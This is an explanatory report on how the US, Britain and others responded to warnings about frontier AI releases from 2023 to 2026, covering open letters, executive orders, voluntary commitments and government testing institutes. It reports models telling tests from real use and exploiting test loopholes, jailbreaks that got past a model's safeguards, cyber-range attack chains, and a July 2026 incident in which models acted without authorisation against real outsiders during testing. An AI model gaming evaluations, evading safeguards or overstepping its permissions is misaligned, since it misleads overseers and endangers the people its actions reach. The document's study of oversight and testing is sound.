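# Government action on frontier AI model releases: the warnings and the response, 2023 to 2026

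## The warnings, and what a government can do about a model release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The few companies that train these models release them either by letting customers use them over the internet or by publishing their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Since 2023, AI researchers, heads of the leading companies and official scientific panels have warned that future models could help people make weapons or break into computer networks, or could escape human control.

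When experts warn that a coming model may be dangerous, a government has to settle whom the developer must tell, who tests the model, and who has the power to stop it. In the United States in the spring of 2023, the answer to these questions was almost nobody. "We don't have an agency that regulates the technology," Christina Montgomery of IBM told a Senate subcommittee that May, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. She did not want a new agency to do so.

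### The warnings of 2023

The first warning to draw wide attention was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March 2023. The institute is a US nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so signatories, and that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. Within a year, more than 30,000 people had signed, according to Aguirre (2024), writing for the institute in *The Pause Letter*.

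The pause that the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for did not happen. The letter also made requests that outlasted the call for a pause: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, a system of audits and certification, and liability for harm. The proposed pause was narrower than many readers thought. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

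Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave senators a more concrete proposal at the hearing on 16 May 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked him for two or three rules, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He then proposed safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and get out onto the open internet. Independent experts from outside the company and the agency would audit the results. Gary Marcus, a professor and AI researcher, asked for a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and for a monitoring agency that could recall products. Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses. Several senators, including the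 Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported a federal licensing agency, according to what the law firm Pillsbury told its clients.

Altman wanted licences for AI approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, and not for the models of 2023. He acknowledged that this might take a long time. In May 2025 he was back before the Senate asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) found the two appearances very different. By then, legislators could no longer count on the industry's consent to licensing, as they might have in 2023.

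On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war and called reducing it "a global priority". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Meta's leaders did not sign. The organisers explained in the center's *Statement on AI Risk* that they kept it short to make the most severe worries easier to voice and to let experts see how many others shared them. The statement is good evidence of how far concern had spread among the people building the technology, but it did not propose any measure that a legislature could enact.

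### From a list of demands to a call for tools, 2024 to 2026

The fullest list of demands came from 25 researchers in North America, Europe, Israel and China. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, circulated their argument as a preprint in October 2023, and the journal *Science* published it on 20 May 2024. They judged that existing government plans "fall critically short" of what rapid progress would require. Their remedies were these:

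- Developers should register key information about frontier systems throughout their life cycle and report incidents, and the law should protect whistleblowers.
- Outside auditors should have on-site access from the start of a model's development, including access to its inner workings and the right to train it further.
- Developers should carry the burden of proof, by way of a "safety case": a structured argument, with evidence and claims that could turn out false, that a system will stay within acceptable limits of risk.
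- Governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt their development or deployment when worrying abilities appear.

In their plan, Bengio and colleagues wanted requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows, so that legislatures would not first have to settle how fast AI will advance. They also said it was not enough for companies to report the results of voluntary or loosely specified tests shortly before deployment, when the developer has already set a release date and paid to develop the model.

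After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the participating countries commissioned a scientific account, the International AI Safety Report, with Bengio as chair. The first edition appeared in January 2025. Over 100 experts contributed to the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations, but describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. In the press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, Bengio called the gap between the pace of the technology and effective safeguards "a critical challenge".

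On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand: a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than humans. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Hinton among the signatories. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. The institute counted almost 65,000 signatures in its next newsletter, and the total later passed 134,000.

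In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies issued a warning in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at the first count on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and now has 1,171, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The signatories argue that society may need the option to slow AI development, because the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Yet no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Euronews linked the statement's timing to a major incident of autonomous hacking by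 AI in *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026).

In July of the same year, Nobel laureates meeting at the Vatican urged world leaders to halt the arms races in AI and nuclear weapons (Diaz-Maurin, 2026, *AI for peace*). In September, some world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the AI race. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this and asked for practical solutions. The most specific document of the autumn was the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Chinese and British academics with contributors from companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. Where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds fixed in advance, and the means to roll a system back or shut it down. It also reviews the preparations of 24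 countries and finds that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

The signatories' requests to governments varied a good deal with who they were. Leaders of the largest laboratories signed two joint statements, which contained the lightest requests. In the first, in May 2023, they requested no measure, and in the second, in July 2026, they requested support for developing tools. Neither statement would have required any company to delay a model. The demands for licences, audits and powers to halt came mostly from academics and campaigners, though Altman's testimony was a large exception. By late November 2026, a US congresswoman was asking how many more insiders would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, 2026). Her question has force, but the insiders' joint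 statements did not set out what a bill should contain.

### A warning about AI, and a finding about one model

All these statements concern the direction of the whole field. An official can learn from them that some future model may be dangerous, but not which one or when. Findings about a particular model, by contrast, come from people who have tested it. They are usually published in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its test results, or in a report by a government institute.

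In several cases in 2025, companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies released them anyway, with additional safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In a later case, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came to light shortly before a US executive order of June 2026.

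The two kinds of warning justify different responses. A general warning comes years ahead and justifies slow work such as passing a law, founding a testing institute and hiring people who understand the models, but it can hardly justify blocking a particular product. A finding about one model can justify blocking its release, but it tends to arrive within weeks of the planned date, and the developer usually has it first. In the 2025 cases, the companies ran or commissioned the tests, judged the results and chose the safeguards. A government with no right to earlier notice may learn of such a finding on the day the model goes on sale. Its ability to act before then depends largely on whether it used the years of general warning to arrange earlier notice.

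### Six steps open to a government

The possible measures run from a request to a prohibition. In rough order of strength, a government can:

1. Ask for promises. Developers state in public what they will do if a model turns out to have some dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues called these "if-then" commitments and wanted them as a stopgap until regulation was ready. Twelve companies published or updated documents of this type in 2025. When a company breaks its promise, the government can complain.
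2. Require notice. Under a notification rule the developer must tell an authority that it is training a model, that it is about to release one, or that something has gone wrong with one. The authority gains knowledge and time. It gains no power over the release unless another law supplies it.
3. Test by invitation. A government institute examines the model under an agreement with the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both work this way. The developer can decline, or can offer less access or less time than the testers want.
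4. Require tests. An evaluation requirement obliges the developer to test the model, or to let someone else do so. The law may or may not say what happens after a bad result.
5. Require approval. The developer may not release the model until an authority agrees. This was the core of Altman's licence and of Marcus's comparison with medicines, and here the burden of proof moves to the company.
6. Withdraw a model. The authority orders a released model off the market, or cuts off some of its users.

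The steps are ordered by how much control they give a government over the release, and a higher step does not always bring more knowledge of the model. Invited testers may learn far more about a model than an official who receives a legally required one-page notice. A government also does not have to gain these powers in order. It may have the power to withdraw a model, perhaps under a law written for another purpose, but no right to be told about the model before release, so the first action it can take is also the most drastic. Withdrawal is barely possible for a model with published weights because nobody can recall copies already downloaded, so any control over such a model has to come before release.

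### What a test can establish

These schemes depend heavily on evaluation, so its limits matter. Shevlane, Farquhar and co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities made the early case for it in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They started from the premise that developers cannot build general-purpose systems with only useful abilities. A model that is good at writing software may also be good at attacking it, so someone has to test for harmful abilities.

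Testers give the model a task that stands in for the dangerous one, such as breaking into a mock company network, and see how far it gets. They may also try to get past the safeguards, which are the model's trained refusals and the filters that block harmful requests. A model may have a dangerous ability but good safeguards, in which case the argument for releasing it depends on the safeguards holding.

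A model that does something in a test has shown that it can, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that a model which fails in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one, or after further training, and concluded that any decision which depends on a model staying below a red line needs a large safety margin. They also worried that a system might behave differently under evaluation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, records that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, which makes reliable testing before release harder. This counts against any law that treats a passed test as proof of safety. It also strengthens the argument for early and deep access, because testers who can examine a model's inner workings and train it further depend less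 on the answers it gives.

### Training compute as a trigger

A law that imposes notice or tests has to say which models it covers, and legislators have often reached for training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. For the usual kind of language model a rule of thumb gives it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes a prediction, and four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text thus needs about 4.5 × 10^25 operations. That is above a threshold of 10^25 and below one of 10^26, two values that lawmakers have used. One can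 check the figure from the hardware side: 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about 65 days.

A compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a duty applies, appeals to legislators mostly because of timing. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but nobody can measure what a model is able to do until there is a model to test. A threshold can therefore trigger a notice months before release. It also spares small companies and most university research, because training at that scale is so expensive. Bengio and colleagues wanted the law to apply the closest scrutiny to the few systems that companies train on billion-dollar supercomputers and to impose little bureaucracy on small, predictable models.

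The alternative is to define the frontier by what models can do. The World Internet Conference does this and sets no fixed number for compute or parameters. A definition by capability tracks the danger more closely, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. A compute threshold is easy to apply but becomes outdated as developers get more capability out of each operation.

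### Four questions to ask of each measure

Governments have tried all six steps somewhere since 2023, under very different names, and four questions help to compare what they did.

To judge whether a measure was a response to a warning, it helps to look at the reasons officials gave, and at whether they were responding to general concern or to a finding about one model. Dates alone are not enough, because by 2024 almost any AI law came after some open letter.

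A binding measure puts a duty on the developer and attaches a consequence to breaking it. A voluntary agreement may influence a company that sells to the government or wants to avoid a harsher law, but the company can withdraw from it.

Some duties take effect before a model is released, either when training starts or a few days before launch, while others begin only after an accident. A report that arrives after launch is too late to prevent the first harm, though it can inform the next decision.

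A measure has been used if an authority has received a notice, tested a model, imposed a fine or delayed a launch under it. An unused power may still make developers more careful, though this is hard to observe from outside, and officials may not know whether the power works.

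## The Biden administration's reporting rule, 2023 to 2025

The United States first responded to the warnings of 2023 with voluntary commitments from AI companies. In July 2023, two months after Sam Altman asked senators to create a licensing agency, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight commitments on AI safety. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

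### What the companies promised about testing

The main promise was red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called for the companies to do this themselves and with independent experts for every major public release within the commitments' scope. They would test for risks involving weapons, hacking, and societal harms such as discrimination, and for whether a model could copy itself, which Altman had also used as an example in the Senate. They would then publish their safety evaluations, leaving out anything it would be irresponsible to disclose. A fact sheet for the second group of signatories, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), specified that the testing would come before release.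 But no company promised to hold back a model that did badly, and they agreed only to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments.

The July text was also narrow in scope. It applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank on national security, pointed out within days that this excluded every model on sale that summer. A company that trailed the leaders could also have released a new flagship model that the commitments didn't cover. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered such models by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best.

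Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept their promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the points for red-teaming every kind of risk on the list and for sharing information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence, so some companies may have done more than their scores suggest, particularly on security, where they have good reasons not to publish details. The White House had set up no way to check compliance, which Wang and colleagues regard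 as the scheme's main design flaw.

The White House itself described the promises as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The next step came three months later.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, the part that bears on frontier models, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers. Most of the order concerns other matters, from hiring to health care.

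A president can impose new duties on private companies only if a statute already grants that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president call on industry for national defence.

The duty covered "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. These closely matched that year's warnings. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, and section 4.2 did not depend on a finding about any particular model.

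Alongside this definition the order set numerical thresholds, which the Commerce Department could later change:

- for models in general, more than 10^26 operations of training compute;
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower;
- for computing clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, from machines in one data centre with network links of over 100 gigabits per second.

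A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of the maximum, it would need about a month. The government would therefore learn from the cluster reports who could train a covered model quickly, though a company with a smaller cluster could still pass 10^26 by training for longer.

A company that was developing a covered model, or had shown that it intended to, had to report to the federal government, through the Commerce Department, on three subjects:

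1. its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers;
2. who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
3. how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done about the results.

Owners of large clusters had to report where these were and how much computing power they had.

The third item required companies to report red-teaming results, but it did not require them to do any red-teaming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming within 270 days. Until then, companies had to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require any official to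 approve a model, and it set no waiting period between a report and a launch. Biden had written in the order's opening principles that AI needs testing before people use it, but section 4.2 let developers decide whether to test and whether to release.

### The first reports and the quarterly rule

The Commerce Department used the power within the order's 90-day deadline. On 26 January 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that developers of the most powerful systems now had to report. By October the companies had told the department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models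 and their large computing clusters, according to its *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much officials learned, because the Defense Production Act keeps the companies' answers confidential and the department did not name the companies or the models. When the bureau proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that 10^26 operations was above "all or virtually all models in use". The reports therefore dealt mainly with the next generation of models. That suits a rule meant to give early warning, but it left the models people were using in 2024 mostly outside the rule.

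The proposed rule would have given officials new information every quarter, whereas a survey gives it once. A company would email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The same would apply to large clusters. A notice sent on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then send questions on the order's subjects, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The bureau also proposed raising the network speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits per second, and it left models trained on biological data to a separate survey. It estimated that the rule would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15 companies.

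Officials could have learned of a training run months before it began. Test results were less certain to arrive before a model's release, because reporting dates were not tied to release dates. A company that answered the bureau's questions in May, then finished testing a model and released it in June, might not have owed the results until after its July notice.

The rule remained a proposal. It had not been finalized by November 2024, according to AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), and the executive order that called for it was revoked two months later.

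### Did the Defense Production Act reach this far?

Critics had attacked the legal basis from the start. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, called parts of the order "a significant overreach" of the president's powers. It argued that the Act defines national defence narrowly, and that earlier presidents had used it for tangible problems of supply and production, whereas Biden was using it to regulate a technology. The Utah Attorney General, Sean Reyes, and other states' attorneys general similarly argued that the Act lets a president order materials for military defence but not supervise the development of AI.

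In its proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security relied on a part of the Act that allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what American industry can do for national defence. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security. The bureau argued that makers of military equipment, sensors and cybersecurity software already build AI into their products, so the government needs to know which models exist, whether they are reliable and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. It said the government also needs the results of dangerous-capability tests to prepare for adversaries who use such models to develop weapons.

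LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, makes the same distinction in its commentary on a later dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Biden used Title VII of the Act, which covers information-gathering, rather than Title I, which contains the power to compel companies to supply goods.

This largely answers the attorneys general, since a duty to answer questions is much less than supervision. It is less convincing against the Mercatus Center's point about purpose, because quarterly questions about whether a model can copy itself, with no end date, look more like safety oversight than a study of military supply. If the order was lawful because it only gathered information, the same legal argument could not also have supported a duty to test models, let alone a power to block a release.

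### Testing by agreement

Outside experts did test some models before release in 2024, but by invitation. The administration announced a US AI Safety Institute, housed in NIST, during Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. On 29 August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

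Two joint tests with the British institute followed. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covered biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covered the same areas except safeguards. In many of the tasks, the model worked as an agent, using software tools to pursue a goal step by step until it succeeded or ran out of attempts. The testers compared each model with others already on the market to see what its release would add.

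| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

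(For o1's score at apprentice level, the summary on NIST's website has 36%, and the table follows the full technical report.)

Most of these differences are small. In the technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) calculate the standard error from the spread of results across tasks, which is about 8 percentage points for a score of 45% on 40 tasks. The gap between 45% and 35% is four challenges. Chance does not fully explain the gap, though, because o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. In biology, both models did about as well as the comparison models on multiple-choice research questions. Access to specialist software improved their answers, and Claude sometimes beat the human experts when it used those tools.

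The clearest failure was in Claude's safeguards. Most of the publicly available jailbreaks that the American testers tried got the model to give answers it should have refused. The British testers also routinely got past the safeguards. Other companies' models had the same weakness, and the institutes warned that safeguards are not a developer's only protection against misuse. Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and the public saw them four weeks after the release. For o1, the gap between release and publication of the findings was 13 days.

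Neither institute could have stopped either launch, and both avoided suggesting that they had cleared the models. They wrote that the o1 results did not indicate whether the system was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested an early version that lacked some of its final safeguards. That version had trouble using software tools, and the institutes had limited time and spent much less than human experts would have cost, so the scores may well understate what o1 could do. Still, the tests gave officials direct evidence about two named models before launch, whereas under the executive order they received only the developers' own accounts.

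### Revocation, and a new name for the institute

On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, President Trump revoked Biden's order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records the revocation and notes that some tasks in Biden's order resemble those in the June 2026 executive order.

The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports and removed the basis for the quarterly rule. The reporting duty had lasted about a year, counting from the January survey. Congress had never written it into law, so the president could end it alone. The Defense Production Act stayed in force, so a later president could ask the same questions. The promises of 2023 also remained in place, at least formally, because the new administration did not undo them.

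The institute also survived, under another name. On 3 June 2025, Lutnick announced in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Yet the department said the new centre would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, which was much of what the old institute had done. The department also gave it the new duties of testing foreign rivals' systems for hidden backdoors and working against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

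Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". MacKenzie is right about the government's power over releases, because neither the institute nor CAISI could require developers to hand over a model. Carvao has a point about what the testers would look for. Lutnick wanted the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. His examples did not include self-replication or the evasion of human control, both of which Biden's order had named.

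## Britain's testing institute and the AI summits

Britain has tested AI models by invitation since 2023, with no law authorising the tests. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

Companies benefit from giving the institute's testers access. Government testers can draw on what the intelligence services know about hackers and weapons, and a flaw is cheaper to fix before launch than afterwards. Hersey (2025), of the legal news service MLex, also saw a political motive, describing the companies' closer ties with the testing bodies as part of an attempt to prevent strict American and British rules.

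### Four summits, 2023 to 2026

Britain announced the institute around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The link to that year's general warnings is unusually direct, because Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in a speech a week before the summit. At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A smaller group of governments, without China, then agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before and after release.

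That agreement did not specify which models the companies would hand over, or when. In 2024 the House of Commons science committee reported that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* recounts that the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused.

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more precise promises. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to decide what level of risk from a model would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below that level, and publish the plan before the next summit. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold. Companies had not gone that far in their 2023 promises to the White House. But each company set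 its own threshold, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the company had crossed it.

The Seoul text was weaker on outside testing. Companies were to consider the results of evaluations by outside parties, such as their "home governments", "as appropriate". The home government of OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States, so neither company had promised British testers access to its models.

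Most of the sixteen have since published such a plan, but it is harder to establish whether they follow it for each model. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as an "experimental" version, and it published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. Campaigners complained that year that Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments through what Hersey called a novel way of releasing models. The dispute was about what counts as a release, and the commitments gave no one the authority to settle it.

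The summits' focus had changed by February 2025, when France called its meeting the AI *Action* Summit and gave much of it to investment. The US Vice President, JD Vance, told delegates in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, which the British government said did too little on national security. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security.

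India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Its main theme was the spread of AI and its benefits. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had just returned from India when he told a UK parliamentary committee that the central question there was how to treat adoption and innovation together with trust, security and safety. Governments had met at Bletchley mainly to discuss safety.

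### How the institute works

The institute asks developers for new models, often with some safeguards switched off so that testers can measure what a model can do rather than how well its filters work. The testers look for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, for signs that a model could escape human control, and for ways past its safeguards. The joint tests with the American institute in 2024 followed this pattern. In July 2026 Narayan told MPs that the institute was already receiving recent leading models before deployment, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

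The institute shares its test results with the developer first. It publishes many of its findings as blog posts and technical reports, and it tracks the whole field in a *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if it thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees.

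### The hacking tests

The institute's most striking published results are on hacking. Its simpler tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The harder tests use a cyber range, a mock network in which the model must carry out an attack from start to finish.

One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines. The model explores the network and attacks a web application, then steals credentials, moves from machine to machine, and finally extracts data. The testers allow up to 100 million tokens per attempt and estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that completes 22 of the 32 has done less than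 two thirds of the work.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range, as The Decoder reported. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on another range, which imitates the control systems of power plants and factories. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of the model solved that range a month later.

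| Published | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
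| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be chance. The gap between OpenAI's older and newer models on Zero Energy is clearly not chance.

Zero Energy also tests whether a model can find a way into a network with "no intentionally planted route to compromise" (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The designers of the earlier ranges had built in a weak path for the model to find, so a success showed only that the model could follow a planted route. The institute and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building the new range as a company network that followed good defensive practice, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design.

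Both newer models succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per successful run, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

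The test conditions favoured the attacker. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. A customer using the public product would not get the same results, but the test shows what someone could do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model. The institute said it supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale of cyber capability.

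The government used the result to warn possible victims. On 1 December, the day the institute published, the NCSC called for action in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It told organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The advice fitted Narayan's argument in September that testing was not enough and that countries had to build up their defences, as Stan (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*.

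The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it about a week later. So a government body had evidence about the model before its release, but the public advice to network owners came about two weeks after the launch. Ministers had no legal power to make OpenAI wait for that advice.

### The incident of July 2026

In another test that year, the institute itself put outsiders at risk. From 25 to 28 July its testers ran two hacking challenges 122 times with several models. They had switched off some safety filters and deliberately given the models access to the open internet. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, disclosed that in 10 of the runs, about 8%, a model had acted without authorisation against real people or organisations.

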